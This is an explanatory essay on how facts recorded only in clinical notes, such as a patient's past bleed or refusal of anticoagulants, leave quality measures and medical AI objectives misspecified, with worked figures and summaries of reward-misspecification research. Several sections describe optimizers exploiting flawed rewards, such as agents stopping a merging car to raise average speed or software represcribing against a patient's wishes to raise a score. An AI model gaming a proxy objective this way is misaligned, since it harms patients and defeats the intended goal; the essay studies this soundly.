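# When the facts an AI system's goal depends on are recorded only in free-text notes

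## Structured fields, notes and the objectives built on them

An electronic health record stores information about a patient in structured fields and free-text notes. Structured fields hold codes, numbers or fixed choices that software can use directly, such as a diagnosis code, a blood pressure or a prescription. Doctors, nurses and social workers write the notes. People who build medical AI systems or score hospitals work mostly from the fields, because a computer can count them. This approach fails when the fact that decides whether a treatment suits a patient appears only in a note. The same problem can arise wherever an organization scores software on a database while its staff write their reasons somewhere else, but medicine is where researchers have compared fields with notes patient by patient.

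### A patient without a prescription

A hypothetical 78-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. Doctors usually prescribe an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, to prevent a stroke. Her structured fields contain her age and sex, diagnosis codes for atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure and diabetes, and a medication list with no anticoagulant. In the note from her last visit, her doctor wrote that another hospital stopped her warfarin (an anticoagulant) two years ago after a stomach bleed, and that she declined to restart it.

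Her lack of an anticoagulant looks like an oversight if you read only the fields. Clinicians estimate stroke risk in atrial fibrillation with a score called CHA2DS2-VASc. She has five points: two for being 75 or older, and one each for high blood pressure, diabetes and being female. American guidelines recommend an anticoagulant for women with three or more points. A rule that counts at-risk patients without a prescription therefore counts her as a failure of care.

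Rules in actual use are more careful than that. One is CMS's *Quality ID #326* (2026), a measure from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the US public insurance program for older and disabled people. It gives the percentage of at-risk patients with atrial fibrillation who have a prescription for an oral anticoagulant, and it sorts patients into four groups:

1. prescribed;
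2. not prescribed, for a documented medical reason;
3. not prescribed, for a documented patient reason, such as a preference against the drug;
4. not prescribed, reason not given.

Patients with a documented reason are exceptions to the rule and drop out of the calculation. Every measure in the new atrial fibrillation set summarized in the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) also leaves out patients who decline the care and those for whom the clinician judges it inappropriate.

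So the people who write the rules would not call the invented patient a failure. But each of the four groups has its own code, and somebody has to read her note and enter the right one. If nobody does, she is recorded under "reason not given", although her doctor gave two reasons. In CMS's worked example, 60 of 100 patients with complete data have a prescription, 20 are exceptions and 20 have neither. Exceptions are excluded from the calculation, so the clinic scores 60 out of 80, or 75%. If all 20 exceptions had been recorded only in the notes, the clinic would score 60% for the same care.

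Her situation is not unusual. *Thromboprophylaxis for Patients with High-risk Atrial Fibrillation and Flutter* covers 227 high-risk patients who went home from an emergency department without an anticoagulant. Physicians had documented a bleeding risk for 29 of them and a refusal with no explanation for another 20. Sometimes the field itself may be wrong. In *An Automated Clinical Alert System for Newly-Diagnosed Atrial Fibrillation*, researchers reviewed the charts of 151 high-risk patients with no warfarin prescription and found 16 for whom the clinical team had written that the patient was taking warfarin, or should be.

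In the invented note, the doctor recorded that the patient declined warfarin, but not whether anyone offered her a newer drug such as apixaban. A strict reviewer might want to know that before accepting the exception. Reading a note often requires this sort of judgment, which is one reason people prefer to count fields.

### Who fills the fields and who writes the notes

*A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* (Gianfrancesco and Goldstein, 2021) describes the modern electronic health record as a technology optimized for billing, scheduling and clinical record keeping. Its fields hold results sent by laboratories, drug orders that prescribers enter through forms, and addresses and insurance details entered by front-desk staff. After the visit, professional coders read the record and assign the diagnosis codes that go on the bill.

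Clinicians write notes for other readers. *Quality of outpatient clinical notes* describes the note as the main tool for documenting care and communicating plans, and links its quality to legal disputes and the justification of payment. A sentence about a bleed serves all of these purposes without anyone copying it into a structured field. Copying also takes time. Emergency clinicians in *Understanding the perceived role of electronic health records and workflow fragmentation* described entering data by hand, through separate processes for care, billing and regulators. *Exploring Physicians’ Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* reports that clinicians short of time may be reluctant to do structured entry unless they see a significant benefit. Some clinicians now use "ambient" AI tools that listen to the visit and draft the note. The editorial *Lost in the Edit* objects that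 such drafts keep what people said in the room but lose what the clinician was thinking. If that is right, the drafts could omit the reason behind a decision, which is the kind of fact at issue here.

Diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization publishes. The United States uses its own version, ICD-10-CM, in which I48.91 stands for atrial fibrillation of unspecified type. The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (CMS and NCHS, 2026) contain the rules for assigning codes. A diagnosis code requires a statement that the patient has the condition, and with a few exceptions that statement must come from the practitioner legally accountable for the diagnosis. When the record contains a detail that no specific code covers, the coder picks an "other" code, and the detail remains only in the text.

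A notes-only fact is stated in a note and has no equivalent in any structured field of the same record. Sometimes the database has no field for it. KnowLab's *Why bother using free-text clinical notes for research or patient care?* gives the example of MIMIC, a widely used research database of intensive-care stays, where the drugs that people were taking at admission appear only in the notes. In other cases the field exists but is left empty. Kohane, Aronow and colleagues (2021), in *What Every Reader Should Know About Studies Using Electronic Health Record Data*, point to smoking history, which has standard codes that clinicians seldom use, so a patient without a smoking code may well smoke. More generally, Gianfrancesco and Goldstein note that diagnosis codes tend to have high specificity (few people without a condition get its code) and low sensitivity (many people with the condition do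 not get it). A code is therefore decent evidence that a patient has the condition, but a missing code is much weaker evidence that they do not.

### Z codes

The ICD-10-CM codes for social circumstances, Z55 to Z65, are the clearest case of codes that exist but go unused. Usually called Z codes, they cover schooling, work, housing and similar matters, with Z59.0 standing for homelessness. The coding rules are looser for Z codes than for diagnoses. *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Chatterjee, Macneal and Roberts, 2025) explains that a coder can rely on what a nurse, social worker or case manager wrote. Even so, only 2.1% of the about 7.07 million Medicare patients who were in hospital in 2022 had a Z code on their first stay of the year.

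Hospitals record these Z codes more often for some kinds of patients than for others. Within the same hospital, Chatterjee and colleagues estimated that 19.2% of admissions for mental health or disability carried one, against 0.7% of surgical admissions. Patients with the most severe other illnesses had Z codes less often than the healthiest, perhaps because staff had more urgent things to write down. As a result, social risk in the data is associated with a *lower* predicted risk of death, which the researchers call spurious. A model trained on these fields inherits that pattern.

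Enich, Tiderington and Cantor (2025), in *Physician explanation of Z-coded homelessness in medicaid claims*, asked 18 New Jersey hospital physicians why the Z code for homelessness is so rare. Their answers describe several steps at which the information can be lost. Physicians may not ask about housing or may not write down the answer. The answer may be in the note but not coded, and billing staff may leave a code off the final claim. One physician whose notes recorded that patients were homeless said, "I just don't stick the Z code in there." In the state's 2016 claims for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, 7,653 of 724,463 hospital claims had the code. Among patients classed as chronically homeless in homeless-service records, only about one claim in ten had it.

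Money is part of the explanation. One of the physicians thought that hospitals code homelessness for inpatients mainly to get long stays covered. Medicare weakened that incentive on October 1, 2026, when ten housing codes, including those for homelessness, lost their status as a "complication or comorbidity", a label that can raise the payment for a stay (AHIMA, *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)*, 2026). According to RACmonitor's *CMS Proposes Removal of Homelessness as a CC*, the agency's own data showed that these patients used nearly enough extra resources to justify the label, but the agency decided that the codes describe social circumstances, not medical conditions. If coding follows payment, hospitals will now code homelessness less often, regardless of how many of their patients are homeless.

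### Note mining

Note mining means extracting facts from notes at scale. Early systems used keyword rules, such as finding "bleed" but skipping the sentence if "no" or "denies" comes just before it. Such rules are fast and easy to check, but they fail on any wording that nobody listed. Trained classifiers replaced some of these rules. People label a set of notes by hand and a statistical model learns which wordings go with the label, usually with a separate model for each fact. Adding text to diagnosis codes can help a lot. Gianfrancesco and Goldstein cite a study of allergic drug reactions in which 46% of the cases found by codes alone were real, against 86% when the researchers added an algorithm that read the notes. The pipeline in *Semantic computational analysis of anticoagulation use in atrial fibrillation* scored stroke risk and bleeding risk from discharge summaries, and did worse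 on bleeding. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its agreement with human experts was 0.78 on stroke risk and 0.54 on bleeding risk, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.85 and 0.74. Large language models then removed much of the preparation. They have already learned from a huge amount of general text, so a user can give one a note and ask in plain English why the patient is not taking an anticoagulant, without labeling any notes first. Keyword rules mostly miss facts or match the wrong sentence, whereas a language model can also produce a fluent reason that isn't in the note.

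### Goals and objectives

The people who run an anticoagulation program want fewer strokes, without causing bleeds that do more harm than the strokes would have, and using only treatment that each patient agrees to. Software cannot calculate this intended goal from a database, so they choose an objective that it can calculate, which is the label, reward or measure they use to train, select or judge the system.

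A training label is the answer attached to an example that a model learns from. Suppose a hospital trains a model to find undertreated patients and labels an old record "undertreated" whenever it shows atrial fibrillation, a high stroke score and no prescription. The invented patient would then count as a correct example of undertreatment, and the model would learn to flag people like her.

A reward is a number that a system receives after it acts, and training makes actions that earn high rewards more common. If an ordering assistant earned a point for every at-risk patient who left with a prescription, it would learn to press for a prescription in her case.

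People use a performance measure such as #326 afterwards, to compare clinics or decide which of two versions of a program to keep. Even without a learning algorithm, keeping whichever version scores best pushes the software toward whatever the measure counts.

A specification failure occurs when the objective ranks actions differently from the intended goal. The sample figures from CMS give an exact example if the invented patient is one of the 20 exceptions and staff code the other 19 correctly.

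| What happens to her | Calculation | Clinic's score |
|---|---|---|
| No prescription, reason left in the note | 60 / 81 | 74.1% |
| No prescription, exception coded | 60 / 80 | 75.0% |
| Anticoagulant prescribed again | 61 / 81 | 75.3% |

Prescribing against her wishes is the worst option under the intended goal, but it scores highest on the measure. Coding the exception reduces that advantage from 1.2 percentage points to 0.3. No sensible doctor would represcribe for so small a gain, but a system trained only on the score has no other objective to outweigh it.

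### Three questions about frequency

How much any of this matters depends on how often it happens, and "how often" can mean three different things:

1. How often does a fact appear only in the notes?
2. How often does reading that fact change the verdict on a case?
3. How often would the changed verdict have changed what happened to the patient?

A high number for one of these does not imply a high number for the next. Many notes-only facts are irrelevant to every rule. A note that she prefers morning appointments, for example, would not change the verdict on her prescription. The bleed and the refusal do change it, from failure to exception. Whether that change affects her depends on what someone does with the verdict. Her own doctor might get an automatic alert about the missing drug, remember the bleed and dismiss it, in which case the wrong verdict wastes only a few seconds. A covering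 doctor who has never met her might act on the same alert and restart the warfarin, and she might bleed again. Even with a correct verdict, she might stay off the drug, as she wished, and have a stroke that it would have prevented.

Of the three questions, the first has the most evidence and the third has the least. Researchers can measure how often a fact is only in the notes by comparing the notes and fields for the same patients, and they have done so for many conditions. Kohane and colleagues, for example, report that only about 10% of pregnant women with suicidal thoughts have a code for those thoughts. Fewer teams have measured how often the notes change a verdict, because reviewers have to judge each case under the rule twice, once from the fields and again with the notes open. To measure changed outcomes, researchers would have to follow patients whose verdicts were corrected and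 similar patients whose verdicts were not, for long enough to count the strokes and bleeds.

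## How a missing fact makes an objective wrong

A fact that exists only in a note does different damage depending on which part of a system needed it. Suppose a hospital builds software to find patients who ought to be on an anticoagulant and aren't, and the invented patient with the stomach bleed and the refusal turns up in its database. Neither fact has a code. That could matter in four places:

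1. The target is what the software learns to predict. As in the earlier training example, a label built only from the fields would count her as undertreated.
2. The exceptions excuse her from the rule only if somebody has coded her reasons, even when the target suits most patients.
3. The confounders matter when the hospital uses past cases to learn whether the drug helps. If doctors withhold it from frail patients and mention frailty only in notes, the untreated patients do worse for reasons unrelated to the drug, which then looks better than it is.
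4. The inputs are the facts that the software receives about a patient when it makes a prediction.

A missing fact makes the objective wrong if it affects the target, the exceptions or the confounders. If it affects only the inputs, the objective is still right, but the software lacks information it needs.

Suppose 100 patients have identical fields, but 25 of them have a valid reason in their notes for not taking the drug. Nurses read all the notes for the training data and label those 25 as not undertreated and the other 75 as undertreated. A model that receives only the fields cannot tell these patients apart, so the best it can do is give each of them a 75% chance of being undertreated. That estimate is right for the group but not much use for any one patient. A second model that reads the notes and picks out the 25 would get a better score, so the objective still favors the right behavior.

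If instead nobody reads the notes and all 100 patients are labeled undertreated, the fields-only model learns to answer 100% every time. The model that picks out the 25 exceptions scores worse than the one that ignores the notes, because each exception it recognizes counts as an error. A rough test for telling the two problems apart is whether a system that used the note correctly would score better or worse. If it would score worse, the hospital has a specification failure, and giving the software more to read will not fix it.

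An input gap can still hurt people. If the hospital treats every 75% probability as a certainty, 25 out of 100 patients get a drug they should not have. The hospital can prevent this without changing the objective by having someone check the chart before giving the drug.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, make the same distinction formally for the case where the missing fact is the group a patient belongs to. Let X be the inputs, A the group and Y the true outcome. If Y depends on A even among patients with the same X, the best model built on X alone can be wrong for at least one group, and adding A to the inputs fixes this. But developers who cannot observe Y may train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. If the proxy relates to Y differently in different groups, the model's scores can mean different things for different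 groups even when it fits the proxy as well as possible for everyone. The usual tests don't detect this because they compare the predictions with the same proxy. Training a separate model for each group, which normally helps, can directly introduce unfairness with respect to Y.

### Wrong targets that notes would not have fixed

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the best-known wrong targets in medicine, though the problem didn't involve notes. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients in the United States have worse access to care, so health systems spend less on them at the same level of illness. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white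 patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

As Mhasawade and colleagues point out, the algorithm did its assigned task well, estimating costs accurately for all groups. A better target could have been found without reading any notes, because the evidence that Black patients were sicker came from signs of uncontrolled illness and counts of active chronic conditions, which were already available as structured data. Adding notes to the inputs while keeping cost as the target would probably have made the algorithm better at predicting cost. So when an objective turns out to be wrong, it makes sense to look for a better target in the structured data before assuming that the missing fact is only in the notes.

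Developers who do use notes can also end up with a bad target. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, examined ten published clinical tools that all applied machine learning to the free text of health records. For each one they worked out what the tool would have to predict to serve its stated clinical purpose, and compared that with what it actually predicted. They found a mismatch in three:

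- A tool for sorting referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists was supposed to follow the hospital's priority criteria. Its developers trained it on past decisions that did not always follow them.
- A tool for cancer patients was supposed to catch depression that doctors were missing. Its label was depression that doctors had diagnosed, so patients whose depression nobody noticed entered the training data as not depressed.
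- A tool for lower back pain was supposed to suggest the best treatment. It predicted the treatment to which patients had been referred, and the developers had no follow-up data on whether that treatment worked.

Each project had the wrong objective because the developers began with the dataset they had, which did not contain the right target, and building a better dataset would have taken too much time and money. They knew this and discussed it in their papers, but carried on because the projects still served other goals. Automated sorting could save time even if it copied old mistakes, the back-pain team could still measure how much an extra source of data improved accuracy, and every team could make a scientific contribution. The developers were less frank about the problem in their summaries than in their discussions. For example, the abstract of the back-pain paper refers to "suggesting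 optimal treatments", which the model had no way to learn.

Kernahan and colleagues warn that ten papers are too few to show how common this is. They also had to rely on what the developers disclosed, so they may have missed mismatches in the other seven. Still, the three cases show how a fact recorded only in notes can be left out of a target. A team that starts with a table of codes will tend to define success by what the table contains.

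### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show what happens when a system keeps optimizing an objective that leaves something out.

The model describes the world by L attributes, each a number measuring something people value. For an anticoagulation program, four might be enough: preventing strokes, controlling blood pressure, avoiding bleeds, and treating patients the way they want. Overall utility, U, represents the intended goal and rises whenever any attribute rises. The attributes compete for resources such as clinic time. This competition is represented by a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the list of attribute values and C increases with each of them. Once the clinic has used up its resources, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it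 can take.

The designer then gives the system an objective that covers only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. The system changes the world bit by bit, in any way the constraint allows, and the objective rises until it reaches its maximum, or without limit if it has none.

The first result is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a scored attribute, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

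For a worked example they use a recommendation algorithm with four attributes. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The same functions can describe the clinic. Suppose the objective covers strokes and blood pressure, which have fields, and leaves out bleeds and patients' wishes, on which the clinic starts out strong. If the attributes in each pair move together, the figures are:

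| Stage | Each scored attribute | Each omitted attribute | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Utility at its highest | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Utility back to where it started | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Objective at its highest | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The objective does a lot of good at first, because the clinic was neglecting strokes and blood pressure. After the midpoint it does harm, and by the end the clinic is worse off than before it had an objective, even though the score has improved the whole time.

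An attribute's sensitivity, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the term, is the utility it yields per unit of resources spent on it. In this example, it equals 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start, a unit of resources does seven times as much good when spent on strokes as on bleeds (1/2 against 1/14). At the midpoint, when every attribute reaches 5, the sensitivities are equal. After that, the objective moves resources to where they do less good.

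The loss in the example is limited, because with squares the system frees no resources by pushing an omitted attribute below zero. The main theorem covers cases without such a limit. It says that optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually drives utility below whatever level you choose, given two conditions:

1. For any level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or bad.
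2. At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor that things get sufficiently bad before it bottoms out.

The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Where it fails, there is an incomplete objective and a path along which the objective rises as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Roughly, compactness follows from diminishing returns. It holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, and if U and C meet some technical conditions.

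A fact recorded only in the notes fits this model when it is relevant to an attribute that the objective cannot score. The bleed is relevant to safety, and the refusal to the patient's wishes. The fit is imperfect because a refusal is one person's yes or no, not a quantity that a clinic gradually reduces. Across thousands of patients, though, the share of refusals that a clinic respects can fall.

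### Weighting, ontology and scope

Leaving out an attribute is only one way to get an objective wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts these errors into three types, and the anticoagulant rule could have any of them.

| Type | What is wrong with the objective | Anticoagulant example |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It has the right considerations but the wrong weights | Staff code some refusals and leave others in notes, so refusals count for too little |
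| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the concept | "No prescription" stands in for "undertreated" |
| Scope | It measures the right thing over too small an area | The rule looks for bleeds treated at this hospital, and hers happened at another |

An objective that ignores refusals probably belongs in the ontological row, because Pan and colleagues classed a pandemic-policy reward that ignored political cost as ontological. One could also call it a misweighting, with refusals given a weight of zero. Better weights alone won't fix it in either case, because a designer cannot put a weight on something that isn't in the data.

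"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" tests nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks: road traffic, COVID policy, an Atari game and insulin dosing. The researchers trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones, mostly varying the size of the agents' neural networks. In five of the nine cases, the true reward dropped as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five, the drop came with a sudden change in behavior. In one traffic task, the flawed reward was the average speed of the cars and the true reward reflected commute times. Agents with small networks let a car merge from a ramp onto the highway. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

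The insulin task is closer to the problem of facts recorded only in notes. Its flawed reward was based on the patient's medical risk, and its true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment, to represent a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin and the total bill was higher. Many doctors would prefer the lower risk despite the higher bill. Which reward is the true one depends on the patient, and a doctor might mention money trouble only in a note.

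### When the loss stays small

The theorem about unlimited loss makes the strong assumptions that the system can change any attribute, subject only to the shared constraint, that the objective never changes, and that the optimization runs to the end. A hospital program may meet none of these, because doctors sign the prescriptions, patients can decide not to take the pills, and a committee can revise the rule.

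The loss also stays small when the fields predict the omitted fact well. If nearly every patient with a serious past bleed also has a transfusion or a very low blood count on file, an objective that excuses patients with either record will excuse most of the right people, even though it contains nothing about bleeds. The experiments by Pan and colleagues support this up to a point. Agents did not exploit the difference between the flawed and true rewards when the two were highly correlated, and they exploited it most when the correlation was negative. But in several tasks the true reward fell even though the correlation was positive. The correlation was also lower for trained agents than for agents early in training. In a hospital, a field that predicts refusals under doctors' present habits may likewise predict them less well once software has changed those habits.

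Small changes can be safe even when the fields do not predict the omitted fact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the objective covers the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, any gain in the objective is also a gain in utility while the system stays close enough to its starting point. In the clinic example, this is early on, when strokes and blood pressure are far below 5. The result requires an "efficient" system, meaning one that sacrifices an omitted attribute only when it puts the freed resources into a scored one. An inefficient system could severely reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only way to guarantee no loss would be to switch it off at once. Even with an efficient system, the designer has to stop it or choose a new objective before it moves too far.

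They also consider a system that holds every omitted attribute constant. If the designer builds the objective by taking the full utility function and fixing the omitted attributes at their current values, any gain in the objective is an equal gain in utility. This is hard to arrange for facts recorded only in notes. To hold the number of overridden refusals constant, someone has to count them by reading the notes.

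Weak optimization also limits the loss. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that an agent good enough to find the best plan for a flawed objective will do catastrophically worse than harmless behavior chosen in complete ignorance, unless the objective contains a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants. In complex settings, that minimum is impractically large. For a coding agent, they estimate that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would have to describe perhaps millions or billions of outcomes because any one is unlikely to be achievable.

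The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others. An extension lets an agent generalize within clusters of similar outcomes, but the paper argues that the requirement would remain huge. The assumption seems very strong for medicine, where a doctor who understands one refusal knows roughly how to handle the next. The paper's result about restrained agents is more useful for hospitals. If a penalty keeps the agent close to the baseline, even a tiny amount of information is enough for some objective to do better than the baseline. The theorem shows only that a suitable objective and degree of restraint exist, not how to find them. But it fits the clinic example, where a little optimization helped and a lot did harm. A reminder that doctors can dismiss applies very little optimization pressure, while software that chooses treatments itself after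 long training on a prescription score would apply a great deal.

### Why nobody writes the complete objective

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue from economics that designers generally can't put everything that matters into the objective, which would be the obvious remedy. They compare a reward for an AI system to a contract with a person. The ideal contract would specify the payment for every action in every circumstance, but economists and lawyers have known for decades that people can rarely write one. In their example, a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop.

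Some of the reasons contracts are incomplete carry over directly to AI. People cannot think of every circumstance in advance, and thinking of more and writing them down takes effort, so at some point the designer stops. Some facts are "non-contractible", which means that whoever enforces the contract cannot observe them, or cannot verify them at reasonable cost even if they can be observed. The closest counterpart in AI is a reward that nobody yet knows how to implement. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a court to fill it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

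This argument applies fully to any attempt to list every possible exception to a treatment rule, but less strongly to facts already in the notes. The doctor in the invented case foresaw the problem, observed it and wrote it down. The software behind the measure cannot verify what she wrote, but a person could do so from the chart in a few minutes. Her refusal is therefore non-contractible mainly because reading notes takes time and effort, which can be reduced.

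Mortgage lending shows how lenders can lose the incentive to gather facts that investors cannot verify. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studies American subprime mortgages, or loans to borrowers with weak credit, issued from 1997 to 2006. Lenders can document "hard" information about an applicant, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. "Soft" information, such as a loan officer's impression that the applicant may soon lose a job, takes time to gather, and outsiders cannot verify it. A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to gather both, since it loses money if the borrower defaults. But lenders were increasingly selling their loans to investors, who could see only the hard information. Investors would pay the same whether or not anyone had asked about the applicant's job, so lenders had less reason to gather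 soft information.

The economists had no direct record of the soft information, so they inferred from interest rates that it had disappeared. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in rates on new loans. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were relying much less on other information. Rajan and colleagues then fitted a model of defaults to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults, and the errors were worst for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information had been most useful. The errors were smaller when borrowers had fully documented their jobs, income and assets. When the researchers fitted the model to some of the early years and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero.

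Falling house prices explain part of the failure, but about half of the prediction error remained after the researchers accounted for them. Securitization, the sale of loans to investors, cannot be the only reason such models fail, because mortgage models have also failed in a period with almost no private securitization.

The default model lacked soft information in both periods. This did little harm at first because lenders still relied on that information to turn applicants away before the model was used. A rule about anticoagulants may likewise look harmless because doctors know about the refusals and overrule it. If clinics came to depend on the score and stopped asking patients why they had quit the drug, the same rule applied to the same fields would do more harm. Doctors do have one incentive that those lenders lost, because they usually keep their patients.

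### A break-even rate for acting on flags

An objective that ignores exceptions may still do more good than harm. Suppose the hospital's software flags apparently undertreated patients and the hospital acts on every flag. Let b be the gain from acting on a correct flag, h the harm from acting on a patient with a valid exception, and r the share of flagged patients who have one. The expected value per flag is

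(1 − r)b − rh

which turns negative when r exceeds b/(b + h). If b is 1 and h is 3, so that one wrongful prescription cancels the good of three correct ones, the threshold is 25%.

| Flagged patients with a valid exception | Expected value per flag | Credit per flag under the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | −0.6 | 1 |

The last column shows that an objective that counts prescriptions gives the same credit at every rate of exceptions, so the score can't be used to detect the problem. The specification fails whenever r is above zero, but acting on every flag is worse than doing nothing only when r is past the threshold. A later section covers studies in which reviewers reread apparent failures, which can be used to estimate r.

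The threshold depends heavily on what action the software takes. If it only sends a reminder, the harm to a patient with an exception may be a tenth of the benefit to a patient without one, and reminders remain worthwhile until 91% of flags are wrong. If it starts a drug that could kill someone with a past bleed, h might be ten times b, which would put the threshold at 9%. The formula also assumes that a gain for one patient can make up for a harm to another. Many people would accept that for bleeds and strokes, but would not accept treating a patient against their will, however many strokes it prevented in others.

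A hospital can also pay someone to read the chart before acting. If checking costs c per flag and always finds the exception, the value per flag becomes (1 − r)b − c. Checking is better than acting without checking whenever c is less than rh. With a 10% rate of exceptions, b at 1 and h at 3, checking is better if it costs less than 30% of the benefit of one correct prescription.

A rule can be beneficial on average and still harm one group of patients. Say 100 patients have flags and 20 of them have valid exceptions, which is below the 25% threshold. Acting on all 100 flags is worth 20. But suppose 80 of the patients are under 85 and 12 of those have exceptions, while the other 20 are 85 or older and 8 of those have exceptions. Acting on the younger group is worth 32, and acting on the older group is worth −12. The hospital would do better to act only on flags for the younger patients, whom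 it could identify using the age field it already has.

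## How much of a record appears only in the notes

Papers on medical text often repeat the claim that 80% of health record data is unstructured, meaning free text and other material outside the fields. *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* (Seinen, Kors and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number comes from business data. It was circulating by 1998, when the bank Merrill Lynch wrote that unstructured data makes up most of what an organization holds, with some estimates as high as 80%. The source of those estimates is unclear. Even a correct figure would measure only volume. A long referral letter takes up far more space than a blood pressure reading but may contain nothing that the fields lack.

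### Counting facts in 1.8 million Dutch records

Seinen and colleagues counted facts instead. They took the records of 1,794,209 patients of Dutch general practitioners from January 2021 to January 2024, which held about 96 million notes and 132 million structured entries. Their method had four steps:

1. Software picked medical terms out of the notes and linked each one to a standard concept. It also marked concepts that the doctor had denied, placed in the past or attributed to a relative. The researchers dropped the marked ones, which left about 502 million.
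2. A language model trained on biomedical terms turned the name of every concept, from notes and fields alike, into an embedding. This is a list of numbers (768 of them here) arranged so that names with similar meanings get similar lists. It allows the code "Fracture: hand/foot bone" to match "closed fracture of hand" in a note.
3. For each concept, the researchers kept only the most similar concept from the other side of the same record, with a similarity score from −1 to 1.
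4. They labeled 1,764 pairs by hand as similar or not and looked for the score that best separated the two groups. The best cutoffs fell between 0.55 and 0.65, and they chose 0.65.

| Compared within | Note concepts with a match in the fields | Field concepts with a match in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's whole record | 13% (66.9 of 501.9 million) | 42% (55.1 of 132.1 million) |
| A single visit | 7% (11.3 of 155.7 million) | 25% (9.3 of 37.8 million) |

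In the notes, 87% of the concepts had no counterpart in the patient's structured fields. But 58% of the structured concepts had no counterpart in the notes, so software that read only the notes would also miss a lot. The 435 million unmatched note concepts make up 77% of the total when added to the 132 million structured ones. The closeness to 80% is probably a coincidence, because the count appears to include every mention, so a patient whose doctor writes "tired" at six visits would contribute six.

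Diagnoses overlapped most between the structured data and the text. In whole records, 75% of the structured conditions also appeared in the text, and 36% of the conditions in the text had a structured match.

The balance between structured entries and notes also varied with the reason for the visit. A typical diabetes visit produced six structured entries and 12 note concepts, while a typical depression visit produced one structured entry and 15 note concepts. Only 5% of the note concepts from depression visits had a structured match. This makes sense, since diabetes care involves a lot of measuring and depression care involves a lot of talking. An objective built only from structured fields would therefore be based on much less information in mental health care.

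The 87% figure partly reflects a strict cutoff of 0.65 for counting a match, which makes the notes-only share larger. Software errors also make it larger, because a concept that the doctor never meant is unlikely to have a code. But dropping the marked concepts removed some of the facts that matter most for exceptions. The invented patient's stomach bleed was two years old when her doctor wrote about it, so the software might have marked it as past, in which case it would not have been counted.

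### Social circumstances

Other researchers start with one kind of fact and look for it in both the notes and the coded fields. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for six social circumstances in the notes of cancer patients who had radiotherapy in Boston: employment, housing, transportation, parental status, relationships and social support. They trained language models on notes that annotators had labeled line by line. Among the 154 patients held back for testing, 48 had at least one adverse circumstance in their notes. The best model identified 45 of these patients, but only one of the 48 had a matching Z code from the same period.

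The figure of one in 48 depends heavily on the definition of "adverse", which includes being single, divorced or widowed, and having a child under 18, because such patients may need extra support during treatment. Those two categories account for 53 of the 105 adverse labels in the test notes, and a hospital has little reason to code that a patient has a child. The comparison also could not have favored the codes, because the group of 48 included only patients whose notes mentioned a problem. The 45 correct answers leave out any patients whom the model flagged wrongly.

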